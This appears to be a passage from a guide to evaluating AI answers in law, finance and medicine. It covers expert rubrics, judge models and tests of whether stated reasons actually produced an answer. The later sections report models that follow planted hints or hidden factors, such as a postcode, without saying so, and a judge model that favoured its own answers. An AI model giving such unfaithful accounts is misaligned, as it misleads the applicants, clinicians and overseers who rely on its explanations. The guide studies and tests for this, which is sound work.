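The system gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true rate of 70 per cent. This scoring is fairest when there are many answers with known results, but evaluators cannot use it to judge the wording of a single answer.

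For a single answer, the evaluator should compare its hedging with the evidence. If a guideline rules out ibuprofen below a kidney filtration rate of 30, "the patient may wish to consider avoiding it" deserves a lower mark because it turns a clear instruction into an option. A disclaimer that could follow any answer deserves no credit.

If the evidence is weak or conflicting, or the patient differs from the people in the trials, a correct answer includes a hedge, and an answer without one should lose marks even if its prediction comes true. Similarly, a lawyer who calls a client's case "arguable" when the legal authorities conflict has described it accurately, whether or not the client wins.

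## Grading justifications with expert rubrics

An expert rubric lists in advance what a good answer contains, so that different graders can give an answer roughly the same mark. An evaluator can describe the faults in one answer's sources, reasoning and hedges in a paragraph, but a hospital or law firm comparing two AI systems over several hundred answers needs a mark for each.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide an answer's quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric marks qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Yes-or-no criteria take longer to write but leave less to the grader's judgement.

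The main example in law and finance is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which the data company Scale AI released in November 2025. It has 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law, with 19,356 yes-or-no criteria. 182 professionals wrote them, drawing on questions that they or their clients might really ask. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience.

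### Writing the criteria

In the earlier example, a café owner asks whether she can sue over a floor that a builder laid badly eight years ago. An expert might first write that a good answer "explains the time limit correctly and gives useful advice". Two graders could easily disagree about whether an answer does this, and it isn't obvious what mark they should give an answer that does only half of it.

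Under PRBench's rules, this would become several criteria. Each tests a single requirement, so the time limit and the advice need separate criteria. Each must be true or false in a way that most readers would agree on, and must contain everything the grader needs. "Explains the time limit correctly" therefore becomes "states that the six years normally start at the breach", which someone who has never read the Limitation Act can apply.

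The criteria should not overlap, or an answer would lose points twice for one mistake. Together they should cover everything in a perfect answer. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. Without these, an answer that gives harmful advice would score the same as one that gives no advice.

The expert first chooses one of six levels for each criterion and then a whole number within its range.

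| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | +4 to +7 | It makes the answer substantially better |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | It is a useful extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | It is a minor fault or digression |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | It is a serious error, but the answer remains broadly valid |
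| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | It makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

A second expert then reviews and edits the task. Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who had not written the tasks to accept or reject each finished criterion, and these experts accepted 93.9 per cent. At that rate, a typical legal rubric of 17 criteria would contain about one that another expert would reject. Accepting a criterion is also easier than thinking of one, so the figure does not show that two experts would write similar rubrics for the same question.

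First drafts of criteria can need a lot of work. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a similar project, reviewers marked 41.4 per cent of the experts' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The experts also had to justify each criterion in writing, which is worth copying because it exposes criteria that their author can't defend.

Even published rubrics can break the rules. One of PRBench's sample tasks is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without having to sell any. One criterion in its rubric gives ten points for naming all four listed steps, so an answer that names three gets nothing. Another is labeled "important" but has a weight of nine, above that level's maximum of seven.

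### Calculating the score

The following rubric for the café owner's question is invented and much shorter than a real one. The answer being graded gives the six-year limit but repeats the earlier mistake of counting from when she discovered the fault. It also advises her to find the builder's invoice.

| Weight | Criterion | True of this answer? |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | States that the time limit for suing over a breach of contract is six years | Yes |
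| +6 | Asks whether the builder deliberately hid the fault | No |
| +3 | Advises her to find documents that date the work | Yes |
| −8 | Treats the discovery of the fault as the normal start of the six years | Yes |

PRBench adds the weights of all the criteria that are true of the answer and divides by the total of the positive weights:

Score = (10 + 3 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 3) = 5/19 ≈ 0.26

A single answer can score below zero. A model's overall score is its average over all tasks, or zero if that average is negative.

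Akyürek and colleagues also use a "min-normalised" score, which sets the worst possible total to zero. Here the worst total is −8, so they subtract −8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

Min-normalised score = (5 + 8) / (19 + 8) = 13/27 ≈ 0.48

The same answer now seems almost twice as good, but a blank page would also improve.

| Answer | Score | Min-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
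| Meets every positive criterion and makes no listed mistake | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer above | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| A blank page | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Makes the listed mistake and meets no positive criterion | −0.42 | 0.00 |

The min-normalised score is useful for comparing categories of criteria. In some tasks, all the criteria in a category are negative, so the ordinary formula has no positive weights to divide by. Normalising also means the result doesn't depend on whether a criterion is worded as a penalty or a reward. If the expert replaced the −8 criterion with +8 for avoiding the mistake, the ordinary formula would give this answer 13/27, the same as its min-normalised score. Anyone comparing two published scores should check that both use the same formula.

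As with the earlier ibuprofen rubric, neither score shows the worst fault. This answer misleads the café owner about the one thing she asked. An evaluator should therefore list failures on critical criteria beside the total score, and reject any answer with a disqualifying mistake, whatever its score.

### Legal and financial categories

PRBench assigns each criterion to a category. Law and finance share four categories: practical utility, handling of uncertainty, supplemental insight and following instructions. The others reflect what each profession expects of a justification.

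| Law | Finance |
|---|---|
| **Legal accuracy:** states the law of the right jurisdiction correctly and completely | **Financial accuracy:** gets the facts and calculations right and applies financial principles correctly |
| **Application of law to the facts:** works out what the law requires or permits in this case | **Process transparency and auditability:** shows formulas, steps and data so that another professional can reproduce or challenge the work |
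| **Procedural correctness:** follows deadlines and formal requirements | No separate category |
| **Risk and ethical disclosure:** states limitations and avoids unsafe advice | **Risk and regulatory disclosure:** describes financial and compliance risks |

The category "application of law to the facts" most closely matches the step from grounds to conclusion. "Process transparency" covers whether a reader can retrace that step, much as an outside auditor must be able to follow the audit file. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. A company valuation may show every formula and still use a method that doesn't suit the company, and a legal answer may state the right outcome for the client without enough explanation for a colleague to check it. An organisation writing its own rubrics for law or finance would benefit from including both categories.

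A rubric may still give reasons little weight. The sample task about the bank has 17 criteria worth 124 points in total. Eleven, worth 75 points, test practical utility, and only two, worth 16, test transparency. One of these two gives seven points for stating whether each recommended step increases the bank's liquid assets or reduces its expected outflows.

In the sample legal task, a lawyer in New Hampshire asks how to defend a client before trial. The client used his phone to record a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant, and now faces a felony charge of wiretapping. About ten of the 23 criteria test whether the response applies the law, including one worth seven points for inferring that passers-by can often see and hear what happens in a driveway. The two samples show that rubrics with the same format may reward quite different things, though they are too few to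 show how criteria are divided across the whole set.

Category scores also help a buyer more than the total does. GPT-5 outperformed Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10 per cent on procedural correctness, while Grok led by a large margin on risk and ethical disclosure. For a law firm that mainly worries about missed deadlines, the procedural correctness score matters most.

### Separating reasons from content and usefulness

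ProfBench has 80 tasks, divided equally among chemistry, physics, consulting and finance. Each task asks for a report of several pages and took an expert 10 to 20 hours to prepare. Wang and colleagues classify 62.9 per cent of the criteria as reasoning, 34.1 per cent as extraction (retrieving the right information) and 3 per cent as style.

The reasoning share probably overstates how often the rubrics test an inference. In one finance task, about bonds that pay for vaccination campaigns, a "reasoning" criterion requires the report to call vaccines one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments. A grader can mark this as met without checking whether the report supports the claim or draws a conclusion from it.

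To test a reason, a criterion has to name both the conclusion and what supports it. The café owner's rubric could include all three of these:

| What it tests | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Content | States that the time limit is six years |
| Reasons | Concludes that she is probably too late because the six years started when the builder laid the floor |
| Usefulness | Advises her to find documents that date the work |

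An answer that reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason, such as believing that the limit is one year, would fail the second criterion. This criterion is longer than the others but still tests only the link between the rule and the outcome.

Medical educators already grade reasoning this way. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) combines 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies of responses written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. One of the rubrics, R-IDEA, covers a consultation note's case summary, its list of possible diagnoses, and its explanations of the leading diagnosis and the alternatives, the last two of which test reasons directly. Because clinicians wrote some of the responses, an evaluator can also compare an AI system's score with a doctor's on the same scale.

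### PRBench scores at release and in late 2026

Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models, and the best scores on the full set of tasks were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. They also defined a hard subset, the half of the tasks on which the models had the lowest average scores. GPT-5 Pro scored highest on it, with 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. In a single run with web search, o3 reached 0.40 in law, but searching lowered the scores of some other models, which relied too much on what they found.

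Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* gives more recent legal scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Legal score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9 |
| o3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.6 |

These seem to be scores on the full set, since GPT-5 Pro's 49.9 matches the 0.50 at release, so the improvement in law is from 0.50 to 0.62, not from 0.37. Scale Labs' overview of its leaderboards also shows Muse Spark 1.3 leading in finance, with 59.5. Scale Labs still lists GPT-5 Pro's results as the best on the hard subsets.

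Nearly all of the improvement in legal scores comes from Meta's Muse models. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than o3 but scores about the same. AI systems have probably improved at legal reasoning more than this, so the scores may partly measure how closely a model's answers match the kind of answer these rubrics reward.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI in 2025 and hired Scale AI's chief executive to lead its own AI work, according to Fortune (2026). The deal does not show that anyone favoured Meta's models, but any developer could train a model on the public tasks and rubrics, or on similar criteria. Scale AI has kept some tasks private to detect this, and comparing scores on the public and private tasks would be more informative than the ranking.

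### HealthBench and its successors

PRBench took its scoring method from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The simulated users include patients and clinicians. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also released HealthBench Consensus, a version with only highly validated criteria, and HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult cases. Fortune reported in April 2026 that the first Muse Spark had the highest score on HealthBench Hard, 42.8 per cent.

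*HealthBench Professional* uses conversations that physicians wrote with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. It covers advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. Its designers chose examples partly because OpenAI's own models had difficulty with them, which may disadvantage those models against competitors.

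*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted the criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another, so different criteria may reflect different personal standards. It proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead, using the GRADE approach to rate the evidence. Readers can then look up some backing for every criterion. Using guidelines helps less when a doctor's question falls outside them, and a criterion based on an outdated guideline would reward outdated advice.

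Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tried to attribute these disagreements to particular physicians or criteria, but 81.8 per cent of the variation remained unexplained. Most cases (94.1 per cent) had only two graders, so most disagreements had no majority. Because no physician graded the same case twice, the analysis could not separate lasting differences of opinion from occasional slips.

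### Direct comparisons by physicians

Graders can also choose the better of two answers without a rubric. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, with 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, in one week of June 2026. A language model lightly rewrote the questions to remove identifying details.

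The graders, 149 practising physicians, received questions from their own specialties. For each question they saw two anonymous answers, each from OpenEvidence or one of three general-purpose models. They compared the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, and could rate them about equal. The main result is each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

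| Win difference, in percentage points | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |

The physicians often saw no clear difference between the answers. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won on accuracy in 45 per cent of comparisons and lost in 14.7 per cent, so about 40 per cent were ties.

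OpenEvidence's largest lead was 38.8 points, for the quality of its sources. But the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge source quality from any sources the text mentioned. A smaller group who saw the citations gave broadly similar results.

One reason for caution is that OpenEvidence conducted the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company. Another is that only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished the evaluation, and about half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's tool still led among physicians without accounts, by a smaller margin. It also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, where its win difference for accuracy was 14.1 points. Length also mattered, since every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was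 the shorter one in 83.4 per cent of its comparisons.

Physicians often disagreed with one another. When two physicians compared the same answers, their ratings on the five-point scale were within one step of each other about three-quarters of the time, and counting such ratings as agreement is generous. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises larger disagreements more, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities. It was only 0.09 for ease of verification, little better than chance, so "verifiable" would be a poor criterion unless the rubric specified what the reader must be able to find.

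Feng and colleagues argue that direct comparisons are more accurate than rubrics in expert fields, because a rubric has to assume in advance what makes an answer good. In an earlier study they mention, 12 physicians graded answers with standardised rubrics, and general-purpose systems did better than specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. The grading method may have contributed to this result, but that study also used different questions and did not match physicians to their specialties. However, a direct comparison can show that one answer is better without showing whether either is safe to use.

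### Agreement between judges and experts

A language model usually applies the rubric, because paying experts to grade every answer would cost too much. To choose a judge model for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues collected answers to 101 tasks from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then had two experts and each candidate model grade them.

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
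| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| One expert, compared with the other | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

They chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. It agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement is not very high. Scale Labs reports raw agreement of 80.2 per cent between o4-mini and the experts and 79.6 per cent between two experts, so graders disagree on about one criterion in five, or three or four in a typical rubric. A disagreement over a ten-point criterion in the bank rubric changes the score by 10/124, or about 0.08. Random errors like this mostly cancel out over 500 tasks, but they can easily reverse the order of two individual answers.

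Agreement was much higher in ProfBench. Two more experts regraded 1,127 of the original verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.912. ProfBench's criteria may be more precise, or chemistry and physics may leave less to interpretation than law does. Either way, an organisation should have two of its own experts grade the same answers before trusting a judge, since low agreement between them suggests the criteria need rewriting.

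In at least one study, AI judges did worse without a rubric. Feng and colleagues asked the three general-purpose models to make the same comparisons as the physicians. The models usually agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. The correlation between their rankings and the physicians', where 1 means identical rankings, averaged 0.467 over the five qualities for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.2 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave −0.067.

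This suggests that a rubric helps because an expert has already supplied the knowledge and the judge only has to recognise it. But the two studies can't prove this, because they covered different fields and measured different things. Also, with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones changes a correlation by a third.

### Bias towards a judge's own answers

High agreement with experts does not rule out favouritism by the judge model. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the grades for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a judge that was slightly too generous to one and too harsh to the other could still have a fairly high kappa. This was a concern when the benchmark was released, because OpenAI's models ranked highest and the judge was o4-mini, also from OpenAI. Favouritism towards OpenAI's models can't explain why Meta's models lead now.

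Wang and colleagues measured favouritism separately. For each of three models, they subtracted the share of criteria that experts marked as met from the share that the judge marked as met. The bias index is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. In the invented example below, Judge A favours Model X, while Judge B is equally generous to all three.

| Share of criteria met | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
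|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| Model Y | 55% | 56% | 61% |
| Model Z | 50% | 49% | 56% |
| Bias index | | 6 − (−1) = 7 points | 6 − 6 = 0 points |

Judge B would rank the models correctly, but a hospital that required a score of 60 per cent would wrongly approve Model Y. Evaluators therefore need to check overall leniency as well as the bias index, especially because language models tend to accept flawed clinical reasoning and legal claims that do not appear in the sources given for them.

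When Wang and colleagues let judges reason for longer, the judges generally agreed more with experts but also became more biased, often towards o3's answers. They scored each judge by subtracting its bias from its agreement with experts. The most expensive judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2 per cent and cost about $41 for the whole test, while the open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.5 points less and cost 50 cents. NVIDIA, whose researchers created ProfBench, used gpt-oss-120b as the judge when it last updated the leaderboard in June 2026.

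### Criteria written by a model

Bias can also enter through the rubric. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench, an earlier test of long reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. The same model then scored above 97 per cent of the maximum on every quality measured. Its reports may have been excellent, but the test can't show whether they scored well for their quality or for their similarity to what the model had already written. ProfBench barred its experts from using language models at any stage.

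A model may still be useful for writing the first draft of a rubric. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has a model write three to six criteria for each question about a patient, based on the patient's record and a reference answer. The instructions given to the model would also help a human author. The model must include actual values, such as a creatinine level of 0.9, rather than only require that the answer mention creatinine. For decisions that affect safety, it must add a criterion that checks for a dangerous recommendation. It must also verify the reference answer before copying its conclusions and, where a conclusion is debatable, write criteria that test the reasoning instead.

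A model may not follow these instructions, so an expert should review its criteria as closely as they would a colleague's. The expert should also look for missing criteria, because a list of sensible ones can look complete when it isn't.

### Valid arguments that the rubric did not expect

A rubric works best when experts agree on what a good answer must contain. Professionals often reach the same conclusion through different reasoning, and a rubric based on one expert's reasoning penalises the alternatives. In Ghafoor and colleagues' study of misleading scientific claims, a rubric that required the human fact-checker's argument would have rejected about three-quarters of the GPT-5 reasoning that the researchers accepted.

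The New Hampshire rubric has this problem. It gives ten points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals decision on the right to record the police, so an answer that established the right from another binding decision would lose those points. Three more criteria, worth eight points each, concern the officer's lack of any reasonable expectation that his words were private. An answer that makes this one point well can earn all 24 points, despite the rule against overlap, while an equally good defence based on the client's intentions earns none of them.

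The rubric also lists mentioning "pretrial motions or defenses", such as suppression of evidence, as critically detrimental. The expert may have wanted to discourage a generic list of defences. But many lawyers would at least consider suppression after a warrantless search. A grader that read the criterion literally might also penalise a motion to dismiss the charge, which other criteria reward.

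An expert can make a criterion fairer by describing what the argument has to achieve, as in "cites binding authority for a right to record police officers in public, such as *Glik v. Cunniffe*". But the grader must then know whether another case is binding, so the criterion is no longer self-contained. A list of acceptable authorities avoids this problem but will never be complete.

A rubric can also miss errors that its writers didn't expect. If an answer to the New Hampshire question cited an invented precedent, none of the sample's criteria would deduct points for it. The rubric also gives full credit for a correct statement even if the next paragraph contradicts it, unless a criterion covers the contradiction. Graders therefore still have to check the sources and read the argument as a whole.

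To avoid penalizing valid arguments that the rubric omits, graders can mark an answer as "possibly valid, not covered by the rubric" and send it to an expert who did not write the criteria. If the expert accepts the argument, the rubric's author should add it and regrade every earlier answer, because others may have lost points for making the same argument.

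## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An expert grader can give full marks to a justification that the AI system wrote after settling on its answer. The order of the text doesn't show whether this happened, because a system that states its conclusion first, as SEF requires, may have worked it out beforehand, and one that ends with its conclusion may have had it from the start. To find out whether the stated reasons affected the answer, an evaluator has to change what the system reads and see whether the answer changes.

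### Who needs the actual reasons

A lawyer can judge a legal memorandum that an AI system drafted on its argument alone, because how the system arrived at the argument doesn't affect whether the argument supports the conclusion.

Suppose a bank's AI system turns down a loan applicant and states that her debts are too high for her income. That may be true, and a good reason to refuse a loan. But if the system actually refused her because of her postcode, she may spend a year paying off debts only for the bank to refuse her again. Nobody will investigate the use of her postcode either, even though postcode closely tracks race in some cities. A stated reason that played no part in the decision, however good, doesn't help her change the decision or contest it.

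### Three tests on one bank

Suppose the bank's auditors take 100 refused applications and 100 approved ones. Every refusal cites high debts and none mentions a postcode. The auditors then rerun the applications, changing one detail at a time. The results are invented.

| What the auditors change | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 refusals become approvals, and 2 approvals become refusals |
| The postcode in the 100 refusals, which the justifications never mention | 18 become approvals |
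| The debts in the 100 refusals, which the justifications do cite, cut to a level the bank accepts | 40 become approvals and 60 stay refused |
| A note added to the 100 approvals, stating that a colleague would refuse | 30 become refusals, and 6 of these mention the note |

The first row is needed because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. About 3 of the 18 changes in the second row are probably due to chance, and the postcode explains the other 15 or so. The justifications therefore omitted a factor that affected some of the decisions.

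The 60 applications that stayed refused are harder to interpret, because debts may have played no part in those refusals or may have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient. In the last row, the system acknowledged the note in 6 of 30 cases, or 20 per cent. Chance might explain a couple of the other 24, but most are refusals that the note caused and the system explained another way.

### Removing the cited reasons in medicine

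*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models, mostly small or older ones, on 150 medical exam questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts it said its answer relied on. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked it again. Only 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer.

In one case, GPT-4o mini cited five concepts to explain its answer about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial features or the mother's substance use did not. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 0.6. However, rewording the question also changed the answer in one of three attempts, so some of those three changes may have been due to chance.

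Correct answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them later. But a low score can also mean that the evidence was strong. A doctor who cites five signs of a heart attack would keep the diagnosis without one of them, whereas a doctor who was nearly guessing might change it. Scores were also higher on harder questions, which fits either explanation.

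*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model quoted a passage to support each step of its reasoning, and the researchers blacked out one passage at a time. About 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer.

The paper also reports that removing text corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and presents this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. For GPT-5, this is weak evidence because the first rate is based on only 8 wrong answers, compared with 92 right ones for the second, and overall accuracy still fell by two percentage points when text was removed.

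### Swapping the law

Lawyers can run the same kind of test on a legal authority. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. They then asked the same question about Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.

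Most models named the right article every time, as the instructions required. Changing the article changed their verdicts in 31 to 58.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question alone changed 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts, so the article seems to have had some effect beyond the wording.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases in which the two correct answers differed. With confidentiality agreements, where they swapped one contractual obligation for another, verdicts changed only 50 to 66.7 per cent of the time. When the verdict stayed the same, at least one of the two answers was wrong, but the test can't show whether the model ignored the obligation or considered it and misunderstood it. Each model was also tested on only 12 such cases.

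In another version, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe". The models chose a different legal holding in at most 21.7 per cent of cases. The low rate of change is less worrying because the surrounding text still described the case and may have contained everything the models needed to choose.

*JPO* (2026) describes a test for law that is fairer because the answer should change. Lawyers edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 criminal cases. An evaluator who knows the field can do the same with a handful of cases. A system that keeps its old answer has failed, regardless of its justification.

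### Planted hints from 2023 to 2026

In the best-known test, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a new question after worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often picked the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

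Newer models may no longer have this weakness. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar pattern on their three models, the models wrongly chose the favoured position only 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of models that write out long working before they answer. Researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Working that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so long working is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

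These rates were low, but older designs had even lower ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues much more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues report rates of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated Anthropic's test on 12 reasoning models, most of which anyone can download and run. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study, which used the same kinds of hint. Part of the gap may come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three methods to the same responses and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so rates from different studies are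 not comparable.

Young's most useful result for professionals is that, by a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Many products hide the working or show only a summary, so a doctor or lawyer may never see the acknowledgement.

Afolabi and colleagues also added hints to their medical questions, such as "The correct answer is option B". The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

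| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74 of 100 | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80 of 100 | 69 points | 51 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 of 100 | 74 points | Almost none |

Claude mentioned the hint 51 times. Even if it also followed the hint each of those times, it followed it another 29 times without mentioning it. The researchers searched for mentions with software that may have missed subtle ones. The hint was also unusually blunt, and a model might reasonably treat it as information. A referral letter that reads "probable migraine" could have a similar effect, and a doctor who asked an AI for an independent opinion would want to know if the letter had determined its answer.

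Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that fails to mention a hint may only be incomplete. Any short explanation leaves things out, and the reasons it does include may still be real. Zaman and Srivastava had small models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90 per cent of the time. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts did little to make a mention more likely.

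The objection is a good reason not to call every such explanation false. It is less helpful to a reader, who usually gets one answer rather than 16. For an applicant whose postcode counted against her, the whole problem is that the explanation doesn't mention it.

### Citations attached after the answer

Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents that support it. Documents found this way can't have influenced the answer. Other systems read the documents first, so their citations might show what the answer was based on.

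Wallat and colleagues tested one of these, Command R+, on real questions answerable from Wikipedia. They took a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them into a different document, and asked the question again. The pasted words stated no fact, so they should not have led a model that relied on the documents' content to cite that document.

| Where the researchers pasted the phrase | How often the model cited that document for it |
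|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model often seems to have matched words, at least when the document was on the right subject. But these results come from testing one 2024 model with a trap, so 57 per cent is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. For ordinary questions, Khan and Bhuyan estimated one in seven.

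Even when a citation is correct, it matters whether the system used the source, because the source may change. If a guideline lowers its threshold for ibuprofen, a system that answers from memory may keep giving the old advice and cite the new guideline for it. An evaluator can test for this by editing a copy of the guideline so that it rules out ibuprofen below a filtration rate of 15 instead of 30. The patient with a rate of 24 would then no longer fall under the rule, so a system that relies on the document should change its answer or point out the conflict with what it learned in training.

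### What the tests cannot prove

Passing a test does not prove that a justification is faithful. Barez and colleagues point out that even if a model's justifications always disclose when it followed a planted hint, the other reasons they give may be made up. The bank's auditors could also find that the system doesn't use postcodes but never think to test whether it uses first names.

Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one, provided the evaluator has allowed for chance, but it seldom identifies the real reason. The answer may also change because deleting or blacking out text has made the question unlike anything the model normally receives.

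All these tests observe only a model's behaviour, but researchers with access to its internal calculations can sometimes see more. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the description left out part of what the model did. Such studies are slow and expensive, and customers of a commercial system usually can't carry them out.

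### Rules that require true reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and forbids leaving out any principal reason. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

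The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the bureau's guidance. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and would not change the notice requirements.

A lender that asks a language model to make a decision and then explain it has little assurance of meeting this standard. It would be safer to calculate the reasons from the scoring system and use the language model only to put them into words.

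An explanation may give a true reason but leave out another that matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing failed because its assets were too high. The family also owned a suitable home, which would have disqualified it anyway. A language model mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would fail again.

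Arunkumar V tested 20 models on fixed rules for benefits and computer access, where the reasons for each refusal are known exactly. When several reasons applied, some explanations stated one of them completely. For 37 per cent of those explanations, a person who fixed everything mentioned would still have been refused. Asking the models for every applicable rule helped. However, Regulation B's commentary suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help them.

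The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation, in terms she can understand, of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. A complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is what the auditors measured when they altered the postcode and the debts. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

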